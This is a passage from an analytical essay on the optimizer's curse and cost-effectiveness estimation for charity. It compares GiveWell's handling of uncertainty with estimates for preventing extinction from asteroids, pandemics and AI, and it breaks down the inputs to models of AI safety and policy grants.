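The simulation's author knew the right prior because he or she had invented the programmes, but a donor considering the speculative cause that seems worth 74 doesn't know it. Suppose the donor's prior is log-normal, with a median of 1. If the donor thinks that one standard deviation in the true values is a factor of two, the speculative cause's adjusted expected value is 1.8, well below the health programme's. If the donor thinks it is a factor of ten, the adjusted value is 32, and the speculative cause is the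 better choice. The choice switches at a factor of about five.

Sometimes an analyst can derive the prior from the estimates themselves. A hierarchical model treats the true values as draws from a common population and estimates how widely that population varies. If errors are independent of true values, the variance of the estimates is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors, so an analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar hierarchical solution that its author co-published a year after Smith and Winkler.

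For speculative causes, the size of the errors is also unknown, and it can't be determined from the estimates alone. If one standard deviation in the twenty estimates is a factor of ten, a donor who thinks the errors are that large will conclude that the causes hardly differ, while a donor who thinks the errors are only a factor of two will attribute about 90% of the variance to real differences and value the top cause at about 62.

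### Wrong-way reductions

Chris Smith was the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models for most of his roughly two and a half years there. In a 2019 essay for Coverage Critic, he agreed that the Bayesian correction could work very well for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of the results. Most funders have neither, because many of the causes they consider are new and nobody has rigorously measured the impact of most charitable programmes.

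He therefore called the general remedy a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't usually have. The Bayesian correction is simple, but it requires a prior that donors to new causes don't have.

One way to fill the gap is to treat every possibility as equally likely. Chris Smith thought this worked for finding a friend at a café one block away in an unknown direction. It works badly for estimating the effect of a vitamin at three times the tested dose. Assigning even odds to the possible effects would hide how little the analyst knows, when they could learn more by asking a vitamin expert.

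Karnofsky filled the gap with intuition. Chris Smith agreed with many of his conclusions but did not think the method was Bayesian. Anyone who can describe a prior can put it into the formula, even if their reasons for it are weak, so Karnofsky's reluctance to calculate suggested that his intuition was not a probability distribution.

Extreme events pose the same difficulty. Chris Smith tried to estimate the chance that someone would develop whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain on a computer, during his lifetime. He first thought of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and compromised on 1 in 1,000. He called such numbers "hazy probabilities". A model could use any of the three, and the highest would give a result 100 times the lowest. If a donor combines many guesses like these, some causes will look promising only because of an error.

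The obvious reply is that donors have to act. Nate Soares, then executive director of MIRI, argued that people must in the end turn all their uncertainty into a probability to decide anything. Chris Smith, who quotes Soares, disagreed and suggested looking at a cause through several models, funding work with results that people can observe soon, learning more about the subject, and preparing society for problems that nobody can predict. Bed nets do well under several models, because trials, national malaria trends and studies of how insecticides affect mosquitoes all support them.

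His case that the prior is missing is more convincing than his account of how to manage without one. A funder who ranks causes by instinct, or by how many models favour each, still tends to pick causes whose errors happened to favour them, and Chris Smith himself wrote that the curse affects informal judgments. An imperfect prior can also be enough. In the example of the twenty causes, any spread below a factor of five leads to the right decision. But believers in a speculative cause and sceptics may well disagree about whether the spread is below that figure, and the formula can't resolve that disagreement.

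### GiveWell's reply

In 2022, GiveWell held a contest for criticism of its models and received 49 eligible entries. Noah Haber won a first prize of $20,000 for arguing that GiveWell's method was vulnerable to the optimizer's curse.

GiveWell funds programmes whose estimates are above a bar, not just the one with the highest estimate, but a bar also favours programmes that have been overestimated. Suppose every programme is truly worth 8 times the benchmark, the bar is 10 times, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4. About 31% of the programmes will pass, with an average estimate of 12.6 times the benchmark. If the standard deviation is 8, about 40% will pass, with an average estimate of 15.7 times, so programmes with noisier estimates pass more often and fall further short of those estimates.

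Haber proposed that GiveWell give every input a range and run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input thousands of times to produce a range of results. GiveWell would then base its decisions on a low result, such as the 20th percentile. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, a post by another entrant, also proposed a range for every input, but for use in a Bayesian correction of the final estimates.

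Adam Salisbury replied for GiveWell in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. He argued that GiveWell already prevented most of the problem by discounting its inputs, so a further penalty for uncertainty would count the same doubts twice. For instance, GiveWell kept only 13% of the measured effect of deworming but took the trials of seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. It also compared charities' reported costs with other sources.

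Salisbury gave a best guess of 18x for nets in Uganda, with a 25th percentile of 7x and a 75th percentile of 27x. The 20th percentile must be 7x or lower, so the nets would fail a 10x bar under Haber's rule even though the best guess is nearly twice the bar.

Salisbury also considered removing every discount and shrinking only the final result. He preferred to adjust the inputs because staff have a better sense of how much deworming could plausibly raise someone's income than of how cost-effective a deworming programme should be. Staff are also more likely to notice a mistake in a single input.

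GiveWell had rarely published ranges because it doubted that they would affect enough decisions to justify the extra time and complexity. The contest persuaded GiveWell to publish them. GiveWell planned to show 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and to run simple Monte Carlo simulations for its top charities. Staff would choose the percentiles by judgment, because a trial's confidence interval doesn't include doubts about the trial's design, and inputs such as the chance that another funder would pay have no confidence interval. GiveWell would still rank programmes by its best guesses.

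Salisbury's defence works in principle. If each input is already a sound average of its possible values, and the inputs' errors are independent, their product is a sound average too. But each discount is a judgment with its own error, and programmes whose discounts are too small are more likely to meet the threshold.

Salisbury found two cases where GiveWell had not been sceptical enough. To estimate how well mosquitoes resist insecticide, GiveWell had averaged laboratory tests in each country. In many countries the share of mosquitoes that died ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the test. GiveWell deducted 59% from the effect of nets in Chad but 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, and may have sent too little money to Chad as a result. It had also assumed that the rotavirus vaccine could prevent only 2% of deaths from diarrhoea among young children in the Indian state of Bihar, compared with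 36% in the Nigerian state of Bauchi. But a trial in India found that the vaccine reduced severe stomach illness by 54%. When analysts divide data by age, place and disease, they create many small estimates, and some will look extreme by chance.

Salisbury acknowledged that GiveWell does not observe the true effect of deworming on income, so it can't tell whether its 87% discount is too large or too small, or whether Haber's rule would be more accurate. Neither approach can correct a model with the wrong structure. A Monte Carlo simulation varies only the inputs in the model, so if the model leaves out an important benefit, the whole range of results is misleading.

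### Comparing predictions with results

GiveWell has since published ranges for large grants, including those for nets in Nigeria and the DRC. According to the September 2026 description of its method, GiveWell still compares a single estimate with the bar, and it mentions no separate correction for having selected the programmes that passed.

More importantly, GiveWell now compares its predictions with what happened, in reviews it calls lookbacks. It published the first lookbacks in July 2025 (GiveWell, 2025), six months before the one on deworming in India. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) discusses four lookbacks.

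| Programme | Expected | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Incentives, small payments to encourage vaccination in Nigeria | About 4,000 deaths averted | About 8,000 |
| Dispensers for Safe Water, chlorine at water collection points | About half of people use the chlorine | About a sixth |
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets in the DRC | Original cost-effectiveness estimate | About the same or slightly better |
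| Results for Development, pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | Original cost-effectiveness estimate | About the same |

If the curse were severe, we would expect most of these grants to have disappointed, but only one clearly did. Four grants are too few to measure a bias, though, and they are not a random sample. New Incentives did better partly because Nigeria's currency lost value, so each dollar bought more. GiveWell had originally put the programme at about 11x, close enough to the funding bar that staff wondered whether to fund it. Cohen concluded from the lookback that GiveWell's estimates are "pretty noisy".

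The lookbacks also test some inputs much better than others. GiveWell could measure how many children New Incentives enrolled and what that cost, but it had no new trial of whether the programme reduced deaths. In Tanzania, availability of the pneumonia drug in health facilities rose from about 50% to about 90%. Availability of other medicines rose more slowly, which suggests that the grant helped, but GiveWell can't be sure how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

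The error about chlorine came to light partly by luck. Another study that GiveWell was funding in Kenya covered some of the same areas and found far less chlorine in the water than the charity's own monitoring had. Independent surveyors then repeated the charity's checks. GiveWell now thinks the charity's staff had departed from the written procedure, for example in choosing which households to visit, and that three or four modest biases had multiplied into a large one.

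GiveWell has also checked its staff's forecasts about grants. Events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. Noisy forecasts produce this pattern when forecasters don't shrink them enough. A funder of AI safety research could check its forecasts of intermediate results in the same way. But it still wouldn't learn how large the errors are in its estimates of how much grants lower extinction risk, and it needs to know that to correct for the curse.

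## How were the first estimates for preventing extinction made?

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner was astonished at how rarely people discuss threats to the whole human race, and he proposed a rule for how much to spend on preventing them. As the policy magazine *Resources* summarises it, spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, $1 billion should be spent this year on preventing it. Posner used the example of an asteroid strike to argue that governments were doing too little. According to *Resources*, the United States was spending about $4 million a year on detecting asteroids.

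The rule gives a ceiling for spending, because $1 billion is worth paying only if it removes the whole risk. If it removes half, the expected benefit is $500 million. The rule also needs a dollar value for human extinction, and almost any budget can be justified by changing that value. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) describes a calculation that values every present and future life at $50,000, which puts the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. The writer Bryan Walsh concluded that spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent a cataclysmic asteroid strike would make economic sense, though this is more than nine times the value of the world economy.

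Those two figures imply a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000, which is far too high for an asteroid that could end humanity. *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* (2016), a page by AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, cites a 2010 American report's estimate that asteroids 10 km wide hit the Earth about once in 100 million years. At that rate, the ceiling falls to $1.5 trillion a year.

Posner's complaint is valid even without counting future generations. A 1 in 100 million chance each year of killing all 7 billion people amounts to 70 expected deaths a year. If preventing a death is worth $9 million, a typical government valuation, then eliminating the risk is worth up to $630 million a year, more than 150 times what the United States was spending. Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person.

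### Two estimates for asteroids

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Jason Matheny estimated what a programme to find and deflect asteroids would cost per year of human life saved. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, updated his work for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, but assessed the searches astronomers had already carried out.

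| Input | 2007 estimate | 2021 estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per century of an impact by an asteroid at least 10 km wide | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.5 million | Measured, from past impacts |
| Chance that the impact would end humanity | 100% | 1% | Assumed |
| Share of the harm averted | 50% | 5% | Assumed |
| Cost | $20 billion | $600 million | Projected in 2007, actual spending in 2021 |
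| Future at stake | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years | 10¹⁴ lives | Assumed |
| Result | $2.50 per life-year | $18,000 per life | |

Matheny assumed that 10 billion people would be alive at any time for the next 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* survived, for a total of 1.6 × 10¹⁶ life-years. Multiplying this by a 1 in 1 million risk and by 50% gives 8 billion life-years saved in expectation. Dividing $20 billion by 8 billion gives $2.50 per life-year. Some later summaries give the programme's cost as $1 billion, but with the other inputs unchanged that would lower the result to about 13 cents.

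If a life lasts 70 years, Matheny's estimate comes to $175 per life, about a hundredth of Newberry's. Newberry thought a large impact was a hundred times less likely to kill everyone and that people were ten times less likely to be able to prevent the harm. Newberry's lower search cost offset only part of these differences, and asteroid frequency explains almost none of the gap.

Neither pair of assumptions is well supported. Newberry calls the 5% a placeholder and notes that some people might survive because humanity is spread across so many environments. Matheny's 50% may be too optimistic, since AI Impacts reports that current technology may be unable to deflect an object large enough to cause extinction.

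Newberry made a second estimate that doesn't depend on extinction. An asteroid between 1 km and 10 km wide had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of hitting the Earth in a century, and might kill a quarter of the population, or about 1.9 billion people. With the same 5% placeholder, the searches cost about $31,600 per life saved. Newberry calls this a robust lower bound on cost-effectiveness, but it depends on the placeholder. At 50%, which he uses elsewhere as an illustration, the cost would be about $3,200 per life, slightly less than the $3,500 he gives for the best traditional charities.

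The searches have since lowered the measured risk. Astronomers have tracked more than 95% of nearby asteroids over 1 km wide and very probably all of those over 10 km. The estimated chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction this century is now about 1 in 150 million, a hundredth of the earlier figure for a large impact. Finishing the work might cost $1.2 billion, twice what the searches have cost so far, so further spending should save far fewer lives per dollar than past spending did.

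Newberry estimates that finishing the search would cost just under $1,800 per life saved, a tenth of the $18,000 for past searches. The lower estimate leaves out the 1% chance of extinction and the 5% chance of averting the harm. With both included, finishing the search costs about $3.6 million per life, 200 times as much as past searches. A reader who compared only the published results would wrongly conclude that additional spending saves more lives per dollar than past spending did.

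### Three ways to estimate the risk of a pandemic

No pandemic has ever come close to ending humanity, so there is no record of how often it happens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, tried three substitutes:

1. They used an informal survey from a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophes. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would.
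2. They started from a risk assessment of American experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which put the yearly chance of an accidental global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. They doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries. They then assumed that 1 in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe.
3. They extrapolated from past attacks and wars. In data on chemical and biological terrorism, attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about a third as common. If that pattern continued all the way up, about 1 attack in 70,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack of that size would lead to extinction. A similar calculation for wars gave a risk about a third as large.

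For the cost of prevention, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a World Bank estimate that $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year for five years would bring the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum standards and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They put the cost of a century of this protection at $250 billion. They assumed that the protection would lower extinction risk by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would design a disease to get past medical defences.

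The cost per life-year is C / (N × L × R), where C is the $250 billion, N is the expected number of extinctions in a century, L is 10¹⁶ future life-years and R is the 1% reduction.

| Source of the risk estimate | Expected extinctions per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.0005 to 0.02 | $0.125 to $5 |
| Laboratory research | 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31 to $1,600 |
| Past attacks and wars | 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18 to $50 |

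The highest result is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Saving a life with nets in Nigeria costs about $4,300 and adds 25 healthy years, which works out to roughly $170 per year of healthy life. Biosecurity therefore looks at least 30 times better than nets on the survey's numbers and up to nine times worse on the laboratory numbers.

Even these ranges understate the uncertainty. The survey's low figure is for natural pandemics and its high figure for engineered ones, so the range covers two separate risks, not two opinions about one. Likewise, the range in the last row has a figure for wars at one end and a figure for terrorism at the other. The range for laboratory research reflects uncertainty about accidents but not about the 1 in 10,000 figure, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie call "somewhat arbitrary". If the right figure were 1 in a million, every cost in that row would be a hundred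 times higher.

The extrapolation is based on real data, but its result is very sensitive to the pattern in those data. Extending the pattern to 5 billion deaths magnifies any error. For example, raising the exponent that describes the pattern from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the worst attacks about nine times rarer. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their historical models miss the main source of danger, which is technology that gives many more people access to advanced weapons.

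They argue that uncertainty is no reason to be less concerned, since a risk that looks tiny could easily be larger. This follows from averaging over the possibilities, but the result then depends mostly on the weakest evidence. Suppose a funder gives the survey's 2% only a 10% chance of being right and otherwise assumes no risk. The cost is still $1.25 per life-year, far below both estimates based on historical data.

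Millett and Snyder-Beattie intended the figures for order-of-magnitude comparisons, and concluded that society should pay for more research on these risks before committing large sums. Their most secure finding is that preventing extinction from biological threats costs less per life-year than preventing smaller biological attacks. If the same $250 billion were spent on preventing attacks that kill 10,000 to 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost at least $250,000, more than 100 times their highest figure for extinction. This ranking depends on counting future generations. When they discounted future benefits at 5% a year, only the survey's figures compared well with ordinary health spending in rich countries.

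### Eight lives per dollar

Anna Salamon, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), presented an early estimate for AI at the institute's 2009 conference. She gave an 80% chance that somebody would eventually build advanced AI, and an 80% chance that such an AI would kill everyone if its builders took no precautions. She multiplied these by the chance that people would manage to make AI safe, and by a 30% chance that current work would be the reason they managed it. The result was a 7% chance that current work would save the world. The three percentages given here multiply to 19%, so she must have put the chance that people would make AI safe at a little under 40%.

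Seven per cent of 7 billion people is 490 million lives. Salamon told the audience that $100 of funding would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar. For this estimate to follow from the 490 million figure, all the current work would have to cost about $61 million.

Foresight Institute's *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* called the talk a very nice presentation, but The New Atlantis (2009) found the numbers "especially silly" and complained that Salamon had rushed through them. Its reporter guessed that the 7% was the chance of the world ending, but in Salamon's figures the chance of disaster without precautions was 64%, and the 7% was how much of that chance the current work would remove.

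In later years, some critics thought she had made up numbers and multiplied them to get a result that suited her employer. Others replied that the figure described all current work on AI risk, so it was unfair to present it as the return on a donation to MIRI. They were right, but this is also a weakness in using the figure to raise money, because an average of eight lives per dollar across the whole field doesn't measure the effect of an additional dollar.

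Salamon warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also said that the high cost-effectiveness seemed robust, though it might be ten times worse under other assumptions. She later withdrew the claim of robustness. By then the question seemed more complicated to her, and her estimate of what a donation achieves was lower, though still high.

A similar calculation on an internet forum estimated the value of a marginal dollar directly. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* assumes a 10% risk from AI and supposes that 100 good papers, at $100,000 each, would persuade the 30% of researchers who don't take safety seriously. It treats persuading 30% of researchers as removing 30% of the risk. The post reports a little over two lives per dollar, and its author was immediately suspicious of the model. The inputs actually multiply to 21 lives per dollar, so an arithmetic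 error made the published answer about ten times too low. Such an error is hard to notice when any answer in this range looks equally implausible.

### A price for 0.01% of risk

Most of these estimates depend on how many future people the analyst counts. Analysts can avoid counting them by estimating only how much a programme lowers the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Barrett (2017) took this approach in *Value of GCR Information* because published values for preventing a global catastrophe ranged from $10 billion to infinity.

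AI Impacts used the same kind of measure in 2016, the cost of removing 0.01% (one basis point) of extinction risk. To get a rough price for reducing the risk from AI, it looked at the costs of dealing with asteroids and climate change. Finding and deflecting asteroids would cost about $250 million a year from 2015 to 2100 and remove 0.000043% of risk, which scales up to $58 billion a year per basis point. Cutting carbon emissions came to between $1.3 trillion and $3.5 trillion a year, and geoengineering (artificially cooling the planet) to between $1.1 billion and $11.4 billion.

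The asteroid estimate is the price of removing a full basis point of extinction risk, which no amount of spending could do, because the whole risk from asteroids over that period is less than a hundredth of a basis point. The climate estimates start from another group's rough guess that climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe without limit over 200 years. AI Impacts assumed that emission cuts would lower this chance in proportion to the chance of 6°C of warming, and that geoengineering would do the same. It acknowledged that geoengineering has its own dangers, and that most of the benefit of cutting emissions is unrelated to extinction.

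The unit is still useful for comparing the estimates in this section. The table converts each of them to total dollars per basis point, without discounting. For the AI Impacts figures, this means adding up 86 years of spending.

| Programme | Cost per basis point of extinction risk |
|---|---|
| Asteroid defence, 2007 estimate | $4 trillion |
| Asteroid defence, 2016 estimate | $5 trillion |
| Past asteroid searches, 2021 estimate | $180 trillion |
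| Cutting carbon emissions | $120 trillion to $300 trillion |
| Geoengineering | $98 billion to $980 billion |
| Health systems, using the survey | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Health systems, using past attacks and wars | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Health systems, using laboratory research | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
| AI safety, 2009 talk | About $90,000 |
| AI safety, 100 papers | About $33,000 |

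The two AI estimates are about a million times lower than the lowest of the others. Only a small part of this gap comes from a belief that AI is far more dangerous than asteroids or pandemics. Salamon assumed a risk 32 times as high as the one behind the survey-based figure of $125 billion (64% against 2%), and a programme that would remove 11 times as large a share of the risk at about one four-thousandth of the cost. Most of the difference between these two estimates therefore comes from how much she assumed a small sum could reduce the risk.

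There is some reason to think that AI work could be cheaper than asteroid defence. AI Impacts points out that early spending on a neglected problem usually achieves more than later spending, and that its figures for asteroids and climate change are the costs of complete solutions. Some ways of lowering a risk, such as an agreement between rivals not to race, may cost society almost nothing. But these arguments don't show whether AI work is ten times cheaper or a million times cheaper.

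### Where the frequencies come from

Asteroids leave craters when they hit the Earth, and telescopes can find asteroids still in orbit. Estimates of how often a 10 km asteroid hits the Earth therefore differ by only about 50%, from once in 100 million years to once in 150 million. Researchers can check these estimates by looking for more craters or asteroids.

Analysts estimating the risk of engineered pandemics can count laboratory accidents, small attacks and wars. But the accidents and attacks killed thousands at most, and the wars were fought mainly with other weapons, so analysts have to extrapolate to a pandemic that kills billions. More data on small events would give them a better starting point, but they would still have to assume how likely such a pandemic is to cause extinction.

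The probability of an AI catastrophe on this scale can't be estimated from past frequency. Nobody has built the system in question, and no smaller events are known to follow the same pattern. A century without such a catastrophe is not evidence that the risk is low, because the machines that might cause one did not exist. Two people who put the chance that an unsafe AI would kill everyone at 80% and 8% can argue about how such a system would behave, but they have no past events to count, as researchers count craters to estimate asteroid risk. Salamon's other inputs have the same problem.

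## Which inputs become guesses in a model of AI safety work?

Anna Salamon's 2009 estimate multiplied the chance of disaster by the chance that current work would prevent it. Most later models of AI safety work have much the same form:

benefit per dollar = (P × T × S × V) / C

P is the probability of an AI catastrophe. T is the share of that probability that the whole field's work could remove, and S is the grant's share of that work. V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the grant.

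Suppose a foundation gives $1 million to a field that spends $2 billion a year, so S is 0.05%. Suppose a year of the field's work removes 1% of the risk (an invented figure), and V counts only the eight billion people alive today. Surveys of well-informed people have produced values for P of both 5% and 0.38%. If P is 5%, the grant averts 2,000 deaths in expectation, at $500 each. If P is 0.38%, it averts about 150, at roughly $6,600 each, which is more than the $4,300 for bed nets in Nigeria.

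### What takes the place of evidence

| Input | Evidence | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe (P) | No past cases | Surveys and forecasts |
| Share the field could remove (T) | Papers written, methods adopted | Analogy and intuition |
| Grant's share of the work (S) | Budgets and staff numbers | An assumption that every dollar or researcher counts equally |
| Value of avoiding it (V) | Today's population and lifespans | Moral judgments and guesses about the future |
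| Cost (C) | The grant's budget | Very little |

The 0.38% is the median estimate among superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting shorter-term events. Specialists in the same tournament gave 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate for an outcome as bad as extinction was 5%. Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% in 2022, about 66 times the superforecasters' figure. Part of that gap exists because Samotsvety was estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which need not kill everyone. But nobody has a track record on events of this kind, so there is no good way to decide which group to trust.

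The value of T is based on even less evidence. Jones calculates that the United States could justify spending 5% of its annual output on reducing AI risk, but only if the spending is effective enough, and surveys about the danger don't measure its effectiveness. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, a paper that SoGive commissioned, guesses that the AI safety community has lowered existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points, a 200-fold range. In an early proposal, the Global Priorities Project, a research group, suggested checking how well people in the past predicted which precautions would work. That would be better than intuition, though someone would still have to judge which past technologies resemble AI.

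Analysts can look up S, but its value changes quickly. Most published models use figures from 2022 or earlier, when about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety. By 2025 the number was about 1,100. Funding has grown faster. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

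Manifund (2026), a platform for charitable grants, lists 13 funders of AI safety. Their figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.9 billion expected for 2026, with some double counting because funders also give to each other. The totals are rough because *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) reaches one yearly figure by doubling half a year's growth, and its author does not know the total of grants that funders keep private.

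Dividing the 2025 total by 1,100 workers gives over $500,000 per worker. The SoGive paper assumed $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year. The comparison is rough because grants also pay for computing and AI companies employ some of the workers. Still, a model that uses the old range probably underestimates the cost of research.

AI timelines affect several inputs at once. In *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* (2022), Jordan Taylor gave a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within ten years, defining AGI as AI that can do most economically useful tasks better than a very effective person. In July 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was October 2032 for the first general AI system. The definitions differ, but that is around the date by which Taylor gave AGI only a 10% chance of arriving. An earlier date leaves less time for a student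 to become a productive researcher. The Global Priorities Project accordingly favoured direct safety work if human-level AI is close, and theory and training if it is distant.

### How the errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five uncertain inputs, and the analyst is 90% confident that each guess is within a factor of ten of the truth. If the errors are independent and log-normal, the width of the combined error on a logarithmic scale is the square root of the sum of the squared individual widths. The 90% range for the product is therefore a factor of 10^√5, or about 170, in either direction.

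This is much less than the factor of 100,000 we would get if all five guesses were wrong tenfold in the same direction. In the SoGive paper, for example, the four inputs are the risk removed, the number of people, their cost and the length of their careers. Removing a basis point of risk costs $315,000 if every input is at its favourable end and $10.5 billion if every input is at its unfavourable end. The published range is narrower, from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion.

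The mean moves much more than the median. Each input's mean is about 2.7 times its median, so the product of five such inputs has a mean about 130 times its median.

The choice between the median and the mean can decide where the money goes. If a funder uses the median result for an AI grant, one death averted per $40,000, nets in Nigeria look nine times better. If the funder uses the mean, one death averted per $300, the grant looks 14 times better than nets. There is only about a 6% chance that the true value is as high as the mean, and the best 1% of cases account for nearly 80% of the mean.

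A donor who maximises expected value should use the mean, but the mean depends on how wide the analyst makes each range. If each guess is accurate to within a factor of five instead of ten, the mean is only 11 times the median, or one death averted per $3,700, and the AI grant is about as cost-effective as nets. Hardly anyone can say which of those factors applies to their guess about T.

Analysts can also average the wrong quantity. In the same example, the average cost per death averted across the simulated cases is $5.4 million, because the cost per death is enormous in the few cases where the grant achieves almost nothing. Dividing the cost by the expected number of deaths averted gives $300. A reader who sees only "average cost-effectiveness" can't tell which calculation the analyst did. A list of "best guesses" is ambiguous in the same way, because the guesses may be medians, means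 or a mixture.

Some of the mean is an artefact of the log-normal distribution. P can't exceed 100%, but a log-normal distribution with a median of 10% and a tenfold range puts 5% of cases above that. In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) used medians because very fat-tailed distributions gave "unrealistically high means". He thought his general conclusions held for means too.

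Karnofsky also criticised people's habit of refusing to assign a probability below one in a million when they feel unsure, which inflates the mean before anyone draws a distribution. If a charity claims to save 10⁵⁰ future lives, that seemingly modest probability implies 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, so a donor who started out confused becomes nearly certain that the charity is the best. Karnofsky's remedy was again to judge a grant from several angles and give the least certain calculation the least weight.

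The errors in the inputs may not be independent, because a researcher who is optimistic about the field may choose favourable values for every input. The table shows the effect of a small correlation between each pair of errors, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Correlation between each pair of errors | 90% range, either way | Mean as a multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Factor of 54 | 19 |
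| 0 | Factor of 170 | 130 |
| 0.2 | Factor of 1,000 | 6,800 |

Facts about the world can also link the inputs. If AI is dangerous because nobody can control it, P is high but T is probably low, and multiplying their separate averages would overstate the benefit. But a good research result is more likely to matter if AI companies are willing to adopt it. An analyst who draws each input separately would miss both links.

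### Research grants

One way to value research is to estimate the field's total effect and divide it by the number of researchers. The SoGive paper does this because the whole community's chance of averting a catastrophe is large enough to picture, unlike one person's. Taylor did the same for people choosing careers, and a commenter pointed out that the result is an average. A community of 500 probably has much more than half the chance of success of a community of 1,000, so an additional researcher adds less than the average.

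The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's total effort removes 5% to 10% of the remaining risk. At 7%, growing the field from one researcher to 1,000 (about ten doublings) removes 52% of the original risk, an average of 0.05% per researcher. The next researcher removes about 0.005%, a tenth of that average. If staff numbers track total effort, the same rule implies that someone joining the field in 2025 removes about a third as much risk as someone who joined in 2022.

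Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. Another commenter doubted that anyone could know the shape of the curve. A brilliant researcher working alone might have almost no chance of making AI safe, while an organisation of such researchers might have a good chance, in which case returns would rise over some range before they fall. Neither commenter had data, and the 5% to 10% is also a guess.

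Researchers also differ in ability. Taylor argued that newcomers who don't know how good they will be should expect the average contribution, which is higher than the median if a few people do most of the important work. A funder choosing between named applicants has more information about their ability.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes a model by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The model avoids P and T by measuring an intermediate result, the quality-adjusted research year. For each student, the analyst multiplies the amount of research they do by their ability, the relevance of their topic, their productivity, the chance that they stay in AI and several other factors, then adds up the product over 60 years. The benefit is the total with the programme minus the total without it. Analysts can use the model to rank two student programmes, but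 not to compare either with bed nets.

Programme staff can observe some of these inputs, such as whether former students stay in AI. It is harder to estimate what those students would have done without the programme. The SoGive paper suggests comparing applicants just above the bar for admission to a fellowship with those just below it. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a difference in their later work would be decent evidence of the fellowship's effect.

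Someone else might also have found the same result without the grant. Suppose a grant produces a safety method two years before it would otherwise have been found. The grant matters only if dangerous AI arrives during those two years. If the method is ready now and arrival is equally likely in each of the next 20 years, the chance of that is 10%. If arrival is certain within five years, with each year equally likely, the chance is 40%. Short timelines therefore make a small speed-up more valuable, although they make training students less valuable.

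Finally, somebody has to use the result. The SoGive paper notes this difficulty with ALLFED, a charity that researches how to feed people after a global disaster. ALLFED's work helps only if people listen during the crisis and someone else carries out the plans. Similarly, a safety technique does little unless the companies that build dangerous systems adopt it, and the researcher who invents it usually can't make them.

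### Policy grants

For policy work, T and S break down into different guesses: how much advocates raise the chance that a law passes, whether officials will enforce it, and whether it will last until it is needed. The best evidence is about how long laws last.

Zach Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter* (2023) summarises his study of more than 800 state policies that Americans voted on in close referendums since 1900. He compared policies that barely passed with those that barely failed, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. These policies should be alike apart from the result, so passage probably caused any later differences. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Many of the failed policies had passed on a later attempt.

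Charity analysts often assume that winning a campaign secures about five extra years of a policy. Freitas-Groff thinks the average is at least 100 years. He thinks this is because people stop paying attention after the vote, so nobody gets round to reversing the policy. One reader replied that analysts choose five years partly to allow for other doubts, such as a policy losing its effect while it remains in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that such doubts could justify using 50 to 100 years, but still thought five was too low by a factor of ten.

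Winning a vote is worth less if supporters would try again after losing, and there is some evidence that they do. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* that towns where a vote to preserve land barely failed later held about half a referendum more, on average, than towns where it barely passed.

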